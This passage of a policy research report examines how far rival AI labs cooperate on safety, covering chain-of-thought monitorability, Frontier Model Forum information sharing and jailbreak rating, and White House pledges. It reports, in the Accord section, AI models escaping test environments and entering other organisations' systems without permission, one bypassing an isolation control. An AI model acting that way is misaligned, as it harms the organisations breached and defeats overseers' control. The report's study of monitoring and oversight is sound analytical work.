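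Released code is stronger evidence that the research is real, since outsiders can use it. According to Neuronpedia, the Chinese research group OpenMOSS has extended Anthropic's method to cover attention, a part of the model that the original graphs did not explain. But anyone can download public code, so its reuse doesn't show that the two groups were in contact.

Independent replication is the best check on the findings. If EleutherAI writes its own software and gets similar graphs, it is less likely that a bug in Anthropic's code explains the results. Circuit Tracer is less independent because Anthropic Fellows built it, and even the outside groups had help from Anthropic. Those groups also worked on small open models, while Anthropic's most striking results came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. The replications therefore support the method more than they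 support any particular claim about Claude.

Few alignment papers offer even this much, according to a small pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). None of the ten papers Navaie checked cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers and only one person coding them, the true share that do could be as high as 27.8 percent. The measure also misses replications done after a paper was published.

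### How often rival labs write papers together

The studies described here count AI safety papers by organisation but don't report how many papers two frontier labs wrote together. Their methods also tend to hide or distort such papers.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five AI companies and six American universities. It found little co-authorship between the companies and the universities, but did not count papers that two companies had written together. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students, maps who writes papers with whom. The table shows each method applied to the 41-author position paper, whether or not the study's sample included it.

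| Study | Sample | How it treats a paper from several labs | Result for the position paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 safety papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | Divides the credit by each organisation's share of the authors | 0.27 of a paper for Google DeepMind, 0.15 for OpenAI and 0.12 for Anthropic |
| *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* | Papers from January 2022 to July 2024 | Assigns it to a lab if the first author works there or the lab's website carries it | No lab, unless one put the paper on its website |
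| *What holds AI safety together?* | 200 papers, 2015 to 2025 | Links each pair of organisations, more strongly if they have more authors | A link between Google DeepMind and OpenAI about six times as strong as one from a paper with a single author from each |

The PhD students found that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each produced more papers than any other institution in the sample but were less central to the network than elite universities. They called the labs' research "more insular". Of the three studies, this one comes closest to measuring cooperation between labs, but the students picked the 200 papers by hand. Commenters objected that the sample was small, and that universities might look central because fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions.

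The students' formula for organisations also gives the most weight to long author lists, which are often the weakest evidence of close work. Their map of individual researchers is a better guide to who worked together because it gives long author lists less weight. The link between any two people on a 41-author paper is about a sixth as strong as the link between two people who wrote a paper with no one else.

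Counting papers with authors from rival labs would be fairly simple. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* already records the safety organisations named on the first page of conference papers, although its compilers estimate that they missed around 10 percent of affiliations. Someone could use such data to find the papers with authors from two frontier labs, then read the contribution statements to see which involved joint experiments.

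Even an accurate count of joint papers would miss unpublished work. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the organisations they studied published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. A fall in joint papers might therefore reflect less publishing overall rather than less cooperation.

### Whether a paper can commit an employer

Researchers can cooperate even when their employers do not. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on the text of the position paper, which appeared in July 2025, the same month Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. The labs presumably let their staff work on the paper and publish it, which makes it a joint safety effort in a weak sense, though no company promised anything.

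A paper like this can still affect a lab's reputation. If OpenAI's chief scientist signs a call for labs to publish certain tests and OpenAI then publishes none, critics can point to the signature. This is a mild form of what CSET calls tying hands. The disclaimer weakens this effect, because the company can reply that the signature was personal.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that four labs had promised to pause on their own if they came close to a danger threshold, and that all four (Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) have since diluted or dropped that promise. Some of them now make restraint depend on what their competitors do. If labs can back out of official pledges, a paper by individual employees is unlikely to hold a lab to anything burdensome.

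### What the labs did about the recommendations

OpenAI has acted on the first two recommendations. Its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced 13 tests in December 2025. OpenAI ran them on its own models and on three models from other developers that show users their full chain of thought, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) then released most of the tests so that other developers could use them. They also added results to four existing OpenAI system cards and promised to report results in future cards for frontier reasoning models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) later applied the released tests to two models from Google's Gemma family and found them about equally easy to monitor.

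OpenAI might well have built the tests without the position paper, since five of the paper's six OpenAI authors had already co-written a study of chain-of-thought monitoring earlier in 2025. On the third recommendation, OpenAI wrote in December that it planned to use the tests to inform future decisions about models and data, but an outsider would need a dated decision to establish an effect.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading labs, came closer to giving the recommendations company backing. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites the position paper and proposes similar industry norms, including that developers publish test results and use them to guide decisions. However, phrases such as "all else equal" and "as appropriate" leave room for exceptions.

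Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also made mistakes that could make a model's chain of thought a less faithful record of its reasoning. The position paper's authors had warned that rewarding or penalising a model for what it writes there could have this effect. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear harm to monitorability and kept its policy of trying to avoid such grading.

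Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined OpenAI's evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer concluded that the evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern the accidental grading would otherwise have caused about releasing the models. Redwood was harsher on Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which reports that the same kind of error affected around 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and that this was at least the second such incident at Anthropic.

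Two Redwood researchers had signed the position paper, so the group already cared about the issue. Redwood's criticism shows how outsiders can pressure a lab over a shared norm, though only after the lab discloses the problem. The accidents did not breach the paper's three recommendations, which cover testing, publication and deliberate decisions.

The recommendations may also become less useful as models improve. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models can do more without a chain of thought, which casts doubt on the future of monitoring it. But its experiments suggest that developers can train models to be easier to monitor. OpenAI promised to report its results only as long as monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy, so it could stop without breaking that promise.

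## Information sharing inside the Frontier Model Forum

Researchers at rival labs can write a paper together without committing their employers to anything. The Frontier Model Forum is a more formal arrangement, because the companies set it up, fund it and sit on its board. It runs a private channel where they can warn each other about dangers in their models. Outsiders know the channel's rules in some detail but almost nothing about what the companies share there.

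### Who runs the Forum and who pays for it

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its stated aims are to identify best practices and support standards, advance the science of AI safety and security, and help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It concentrates on severe dangers, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

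According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a member must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a track record on safety and intends to contribute. A model qualifies as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company could be some months behind the leaders and still join.

Each voting member of the Frontier Model Forum may appoint one director, according to a tax filing on Siviq, a website that republishes such records. The annual report lists six directors, one from each company, and four of them have "policy" or "global affairs" in their titles. At its launch, the Forum promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the annual report doesn't mention one.

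Members' fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which would fit a flat fee of $500,000 if four companies paid in the first year and six in the second. Chris Meserole became executive director in October 2023, and the Forum's second employee started in March 2024. The Forum spent about $1 million in the year to June 2024, a fifth of it on legal fees.

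The Forum is legally separate from the labs, but the labs control its board and income. When the Forum says its members share information, it is in effect repeating the labs' own claims about themselves, so its statements do not corroborate those claims.

### How the 2025 agreement works

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders know its terms only from summaries.

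The agreement covers three kinds of information. The examples in the last column use Alder and Birch, the two invented labs.

| Category | What it covers | What Alder might send Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | A jailbreak that gets past Alder's safeguards and might get past Birch's |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Technical traces of a group that tried to steal Alder's model |
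| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | A test result showing that Alder's model can carry out a cyberattack unaided |

The fullest account of the rules is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). If Alder found a new jailbreak, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Alder decides whether to tell anyone. The agreement is voluntary, so it can keep the jailbreak to itself.
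2. Alder checks that the jailbreak falls into one of the three categories.
3. Alder sends it through the Forum's confidential channel, which the Forum designed to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. So far, only member companies can take part.
4. Birch may use the information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. It could test its own model against the jailbreak, for example, or train the model to resist it.

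The limits on use matter most for the third category. If Alder tells Birch that its new model can find software flaws without help, Birch learns something about where Alder is ahead. Birch may promise to use this knowledge only for safety, but its managers can't forget it when they next plan a product. The Forum's summaries do not explain how anyone would detect a breach of the rules. Labs therefore have good reason to share jailbreaks more freely than information about their models' abilities.

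The Forum had tried a simpler form of sharing before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. It has named the company that supplied the information only for these exchanges, and both involved material that was already public or about to be.

Sharing under the agreement also differs from incident reporting, which the Forum describes in its brief as formal notice to a government body, usually required by law. The Forum argues in the same brief that near misses and early warnings often fit better in voluntary channels. If Alder tells the other five companies about a near miss, regulators may not hear of it.

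### What the Forum has published

The Forum has published plenty of work. Its annual report lists nine issue briefs and four longer technical reports on subjects such as biological risks, computer security and outside assessments of models. A fifth technical report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), notes that every member has published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Each company writes and applies its own framework, so these are parallel commitments, but the guidance on how to write them is shared.

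The Forum also supports research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million scheme financed by its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, produced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research.

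The grants are easier to verify than the information sharing because the recipients can confirm they were paid, and other researchers can examine their work. The grants also meet the definition of a joint safety effort, since rival labs contributed money to the same fund. But the annual report does not say how much of the money came from the companies and how much from the donors.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the method combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the method to CVSS, the standard scale for rating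 the severity of ordinary software flaws.

Amazon and Google DeepMind said they had contributed to the framework, and Anthropic thanked security experts "across member companies". Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed it, and the announcement included no statement from Meta. This is decent evidence of joint work, because several named executives described a specific framework that anyone can read. It is weaker evidence that the labs shared jailbreaks with each other, since their experts could have agreed on a scoring method without sharing any.

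The framework is still a first version. The Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. It is separate from the standards body that the three largest labs are planning, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### What it says about the sharing itself

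The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three publications about the agreement: the original announcement, a February 2026 progress update and the May 2026 brief. None gives the number of items shared, names the companies that shared them or describes a specific change that followed.

The progress update, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, states that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, and mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. None of these examples is clearly about a capability of concern, the category a lab would have most reason to withhold.

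The Forum's claims about the results became stronger. In February, it said the information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. By May, it said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example that an outsider could check. A single dated example of a safeguard that one company changed would have been better evidence than a general statement about all the members.

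*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June, states that the Forum had established the channel and that all members were party to the agreement, but not how often they used it. A false statement is riskier to make in testimony to Congress than in a blog post, because a witness who knowingly lies can be prosecuted. The testimony is therefore good evidence that the channel exists, but only modest evidence that members share much through it.

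In February 2026, the Forum said it had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It aimed to share more about these resources later that year. If it does, outsiders might be able to see some of what the private exchange produced.

### Sharing information about copied models

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains on their models' outputs in breach of their terms of service. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter.

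Bloomberg's story sounded more official when others retold it. Bloomberg cited anonymous sources and described sharing that was already under way. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, said that the companies "announced plans" on 6 April to share information and report publicly on what they found. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* credits Bloomberg directly. The three articles together therefore offer little more support than Bloomberg's alone.

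Meserole's testimony two months later is consistent with the story but doesn't confirm it. He told Congress that distillation was a serious security threat, but did not say that members were exchanging information about it. The May brief doesn't mention distillation. Distillation might fall under "threats", since the agreement covers unauthorised access to models, but the Forum's summaries don't make this clear.

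Meserole gave two safety reasons for trying to stop distillation. First, a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, and a foreign government could then use it for cyberattacks. Second, if the copier releases the model openly, criminals can use it with no safeguards to stop them. City AM emphasised the commercial reason, that distillation lets competitors build similar systems at a much lower price. American labs have spent enormous sums on the assumption that customers will pay for their systems.

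The same information can serve both commercial and safety purposes. Suppose Alder finds 2,000 accounts that appear to be copying its model and sends Birch the list. Birch blocks any that also use its service, which protects its revenue and may slow the spread of dangerous abilities. An outsider who saw the list couldn't tell which of these Birch cared about more.

The labs' next actions would be better evidence of their motives. If safety is their main concern, one would expect them to test the suspected copies for missing safeguards, and to worry more about prompts that extract knowledge of cyberattacks than prompts that extract good business writing. They would also object to unsafe copying by an American company. If they only detect and block foreign competitors, protecting their business would explain the cooperation just as well.

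Even if the safety argument is right, this kind of sharing shows little about how the labs would cooperate when safety conflicts with profit. Each lab makes more money if it stops the copying, whereas testing a model for another month or telling a rival about an embarrassing flaw requires a sacrifice.

Competition law may also limit how much the companies can share. Authorities tend to be suspicious when established companies work together against a cheaper rival. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation "would be especially valuable". The request suggests the Forum still found the law unclear after more than a year under the agreement. FDD also wanted a larger role for government, arguing that further sharing would need more explicit oversight.

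### How airlines share safety data

In its brief, the Forum names aviation and nuclear energy as industries AI companies could learn from. US airlines compete for passengers, but since 2007 they have pooled confidential safety data through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). They contribute data from aircraft recorders and voluntary reports from their crews. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses the material with identifying details removed. An airline can compare its record with the industry average but can't look up a particular competitor's record.

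The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs the programme with the industry, has reported that more than 40 airlines take part, accounting for about 99 percent of US commercial airline operations. These figures show the programme's coverage but don't prove that it prevents accidents.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, one of the sources available to ASIAS, also provides information to the public. It has received more than two million confidential reports since 1976 from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA publishes how many it receives, and anyone can search a database of reports with the names removed. A researcher can look for repeated problems at a type of airport, for instance, without learning which pilot made a mistake.

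The comparison with the Forum is imperfect. The Forum depends on its members for its existence, while NASA and MITRE would exist without the airlines. Serious crashes are also public and investigators examine them independently, so outsiders have some way to check whether flying is getting safer, but a failed AI safeguard may leave no visible trace. It is also easier to hide the identity of one airline among 40 than of one lab among six.

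### What the Forum could publish without harm

Forum members have good reasons to keep the details secret. Attackers can use a jailbreak until every affected company has fixed the flaw behind it, and some flaws may take months to fix or have no complete fix. A thief could use a detailed account of a suspected theft to learn which traces to hide next time. Information about a dangerous capability can also show criminals which tasks to try with the model.

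In its brief, the Forum also makes the practical argument that companies will share less if they expect regulators to punish them, customers to leave or plaintiffs to use the information in court. If a lab would report a flaw only in confidence, more publicity could leave everyone less safe.

These arguments apply to the contents of a warning much more than to basic facts about the system. The table lists what the Forum could disclose and how it might avoid the main risks.

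| Detail | Main risk | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | A small number might point to one company | A yearly total, or a range such as "1 to 5" |
| Dates | An attacker might learn that the labs have noticed a flaw or a theft | The quarter, published several months later |
| Categories | A narrow category might reveal a weakness | The three categories that are already public |
| Companies | The lab that shares most might look the least safe | The number of members that shared anything |
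| Changes | A full description might help someone defeat a new safeguard | The number of safeguards or tests that members changed |

A report in this form could be very short. It might say that five of the six members shared 60 items in 2026 (45 vulnerabilities, 12 threats and three capabilities of concern) and that four members changed a safeguard as a result. Figures like these, which are invented here, would not help anyone attack a model. They would replace a general claim of success with a specific one that employees or an auditor could dispute if it were false.

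The Forum already separates sensitive details from facts it can publish. In March 2025, it proposed dividing the results of biological safety tests into three tiers, for the public, for trusted experts and for the company alone. Its annual report describes a collection of about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would help with bacterial weapons, but the Forum withheld the prompts pending a review of whether they were safe to release.

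The strongest objection to publishing totals is that the Forum has few members. If only one company had recently suffered a theft, even a yearly total of one "threat" might identify it. The Forum could combine categories when the numbers are that low, or delay publication until the event is public. It could also publish more detail if it brings in other frontier labs, which it said in February it wanted to do.

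Totals can also be misleading. One lab might count a collection of 400 jailbreaks as one item, while another counts each jailbreak separately. Labs might also send trivial warnings to raise their totals, and Meserole told Congress that channels should favour useful information over volume. The new rating framework could help with cyber jailbreaks by letting the Forum report how many were severe. Different assessors would have to rate the same jailbreak in roughly the same way, and the Forum is still testing whether they do.

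## White House pledges of 2023 and 2026: joint signatures, separate promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made a set of voluntary safety promises at the White House. Four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month. Six companies made a second set of promises in September 2026. Both times, leaders of rival companies appeared together and agreed to a single text, but each company could keep nearly all of the promises on its own.

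### What the companies promised in 2023

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the first seven companies. In September 2023, the White House announced that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI had joined them. Apple followed in July 2024. All sixteen made essentially the same eight promises, and only one plainly requires a company to deal with its competitors.

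| Promise | Can a company keep it without its rivals? |
|---|---|
| Test models before release, partly with independent experts | Yes |
| Share information about risks with other companies, governments and researchers | No |
| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Yes |
| Help outsiders find and report flaws | Yes |
| Label AI-generated sound and images | Mostly, though the companies also agreed to work with industry peers on a technical framework |
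| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | Yes |
| Research risks to society, such as discrimination | Yes |
| Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | Yes |

The promise to share information sounds firmer in summaries than in the full text. The White House fact sheet lists a commitment to "sharing information across the industry", and Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that the firms would share information with each other. The full text commits them only to "work toward" sharing it, and to establish or join a forum that "can facilitate" the sharing. A company could arguably meet that wording by joining a group and attending its meetings.

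The July text also applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available, so a company behind its rivals could release a new model that the promises did not cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House called the promises a "bridge to government action". The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the companies' promises.

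### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive attempt to check. It split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage from the text, and answered them for each of the 16 companies. A company earned a point if, by 31 December 2024, it had published enough evidence to show that it had done what the passage described.

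Two of the researchers answered all 480 questions independently and agreed on 363 of them (75.6 percent). If each had awarded points at random to 53 percent of the questions, they would have agreed about half the time. The researchers named the ambiguous wording of the promises as a core reason for the disagreements, which the whole team settled by discussion.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points, and Apple scored lowest, with 4, though Apple had signed about ten months after the second group.

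| Company | All promises | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 100% |
| Google | 76.7% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 75% |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 75% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 75% |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 25% |
| Apple | 13.3% | 25% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% | 53% |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4 percent against 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. All six were also among the first seven companies to sign, so the gap does not show that the Forum made its members more careful. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices already fitted the promises better.

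### What the information-sharing score measures

The companies' average for information sharing was almost the same as their overall average, but it combines four questions with very different results.

| Question | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| Has the company joined a forum for sharing standards and good practice? | 16 of 16 |
| Does it share information with other companies? | 9 of 16 |
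| Does its forum share information about risks? | 7 of 16 |
| Does it share non-public information with government? | 2 of 16 |

All sixteen companies earned the first point by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a US government agency set up. Apple's 25 percent score for information sharing came entirely from this point. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the last point, by signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

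Seven companies earned a point for sharing information about risks, most of them through the Frontier Model Forum. But the study's cut-off date came before the Forum's March 2025 agreement, so OpenAI and Anthropic had scores of 100 percent for information sharing before that agreement existed. Those scores therefore show very little about what they were telling their rivals in private.

Meta argued that it had kept the promise by publishing information about its models. Wang and colleagues rejected this and counted only information shared beyond what was already public. That reading is sensible, but it requires a company to publish evidence that it shared something unpublished. Some companies may also lack the authority to reveal what they have shared with others. If Alder, one of the two invented labs, wants to announce that it sends Birch new jailbreaks every month but Birch refuses to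 let it, neither lab earns the point, even though both are doing what they promised.

An earlier check had a similar result. Wang and colleagues describe an MIT Technology Review article, published on the first anniversary of the promises, for which a reporter asked the first seven companies what they had done. Six replied. The reporter found evidence of more testing and watermarking but less evidence of progress on information sharing. These answers also came from the companies themselves, so they offer only limited corroboration.

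### Promises a company keeps in private

Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies had published, and ignored news reports, leaks and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company could control its own score. However, only the promise on public reporting obliged the companies to publish anything. As the researchers concede, a company could keep its other promises in private and still get no points for them. A zero therefore means only that the researchers found too little public evidence that the company had kept its promise.

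The average of 53 percent could mean that companies did 53 percent of what they had promised and published evidence for all of it, or that they did 80 percent and published evidence for two-thirds of that.

Some scores overstate what the companies did, so the scores are not a strict minimum. The average score for labelling AI-generated content was 92.2 percent, partly because companies that make no audio or image models received those points automatically. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against them.

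The lack of disclosure matters most for the security of model weights, where companies have a good reason for secrecy. The study's average score for this promise is 17 percent in the abstract but 22.9 percent in the detailed results, because Palantir has full marks in the results table and zero in the text. With either figure, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero. Some of them presumably protect their weights well but don't disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. Still, a company could disclose that it has a programme for detecting insider threats, as Anthropic did, without explaining how the programme works.

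Wang and colleagues defend their method on the grounds that the promises were public and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. It is reasonable to expect a company that takes public credit for a promise to show that it has kept it. For future promises, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report after about six months, listing what they did about each one. They especially want companies to explain whether they changed their behaviour or would have done the same anyway, because an outsider would need to know this to establish that the promises had an effect.

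### The four layers of the 2026 Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

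The pact also has a second name, so it could be mistaken for two agreements. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but lists the same six companies and a four-point plan.

All of the six companies that signed in 2026 except xAI had already made the 2023 promises. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026. Amodei and Brockman attended both events. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) lists them among the executives who met President Biden at the first.

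The Accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at companies that train and deploy frontier models. The last column gives the kind of evidence an outsider might look for.

| Layer | What each company should have | What an outsider might check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Systems that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways | Incidents that the company or its victims disclose |
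| Internal oversight | A team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds | Very little without help from employees |
| Outside audit | An independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | The auditor's name and findings, if anyone publishes them |
| Board scrutiny | An independent committee of directors that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes problems | The committee's members, if the company lists them |

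The first layer covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Its language about hacking followed a series of accidents. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models had gone beyond their test environments.

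One of OpenAI's accidents shows why a company needs more than the first layer. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that an OpenAI model involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed a control meant to isolate it from the web. An internal team or an outside auditor might have found the weakness by testing the control beforehand.

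The fourth layer could help when executives hear about a problem and do nothing. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the Accord, the internal team and the outside auditor would report to independent directors, so executives would find it harder to suppress such a warning.

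### What the Accord leaves open

The Accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures, while the 2023 promises took up three pages. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Neither that account nor Deutscher's mentions a deadline for implementing the four layers, a penalty for companies that don't, or a duty to publish the auditors' findings.

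Without public reporting, the outside audit is much less useful to anyone outside the company. Investors can read an auditor's opinion on a listed company's accounts, but the Accord's auditor reports to a committee of the board. That may be enough to get a problem fixed, but it gives the public no way to know that the audit took place. The 2023 promises, by contrast, included public reports on safety tests.

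The accounts also don't specify how much an auditor must see. One company could say it had met the third layer after giving an auditor two days of presentations, and another after giving an embedded evaluator ongoing access similar to an employee's.

It is also unclear how firm the four layers are. Deutscher describes them as recommendations, but Mascellino writes that the signatories committed to them whether or not they become law. Basu reports that the text refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". This vagueness may have made it easier for six companies with different views to sign. Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow down, called the Accord "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

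The Accord has some of the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 text. They had advised governments to state what evidence would show that a company has kept a promise, and to fit promises to each company's role. The Accord gives Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the same four layers as Anthropic, which mainly sells access to its models.

### Why the signatures show little joint work

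The executives met at the White House and agreed to the same words, but the four layers are parallel commitments, because each company is to build its own controls, appoint its own auditor and report to its own board. In a passage that Deutscher quotes, the signatories state that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, both sign the Accord. Alder's auditor stages 200 incidents, such as a model trying to leave its test environment, and finds that Alder's monitoring system misses 30 of them. Birch's auditor runs a different test and finds that Birch's system misses two incidents. Each auditor reports to the board of the company it examined, so Alder never learns that Birch has a better system or shows Birch which 30 incidents its own system missed. Both companies have fully kept the Accord without exchanging anything.

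The two labs could turn this into a joint safety effort by agreeing on one set of 200 incidents, having both auditors use it and comparing the results. The Accord does not require anything like this. Its only commitment that needs more than one company is to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If those meetings produce a shared test, that will be joint work, but more meetings alone would only be contact between the companies.

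In one way, the companies promised less cooperation in 2026 than in 2023. The 2023 text covered sharing information about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards, which a rival could use to fix its own model. The 2026 text covers general discussions of best practice, which can leave out such details. The 2023 promises have not lapsed, so outsiders can still hold the five companies that signed both texts to the earlier one.

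The signatures are also weak evidence that the companies intend to change. Deutscher reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices before they signed, so finding one of those practices at a signatory would not show that the Accord had any effect. Refusing might have hurt a company more than signing, because the president had invited its leader to a public event and its rivals were taking part. A company that planned no changes would have had nearly as much reason to sign as one that intended to keep its promises.

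### The case for common promises

Supporters see the Accord as a useful beginning. Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that it charts a path toward a standard for self-regulation but leaves other questions unanswered. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg emphasised the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The administration also prefers this approach in principle. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) describes the vice president as preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

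A common text makes it easier to hold companies to account. A journalist can ask all six signatories who their outside auditor is and when their board committee last met. If five answer and one refuses, the refusal is newsworthy. Without the Accord, the sixth company could reply that it had never agreed to have an auditor.

The 2023 promises provide some evidence for this argument. Wang and colleagues could compare OpenAI with Apple on 30 points only because both companies had accepted the same text, and they based every question on its wording. Even the low scores helped show which companies had published little. Wang and colleagues also found that a promise has to be fairly precise to work as a standard. For instance, they could not say what "protecting children" required, so they settled for a minimum that almost any constructive step would meet.

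Shared promises can also do harm if people mistake them for action. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion that a company is doing something significant when it has changed nothing. Legislators who believe the companies already have independent auditors may see less need for a law requiring them. The risk is greater when nobody publishes the results.

Such promises might help the companies trust each other, which favours cooperation in the model by Askell and colleagues. But a signature builds trust only if the rival can later see whether the promise was kept. Under the Accord, each company's audit reports go to its own directors, so Birch knows little more about Alder's audit than the public does. The signatories could solve much of this problem by showing each other their audit reports in confidence.

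### Developments since the signing

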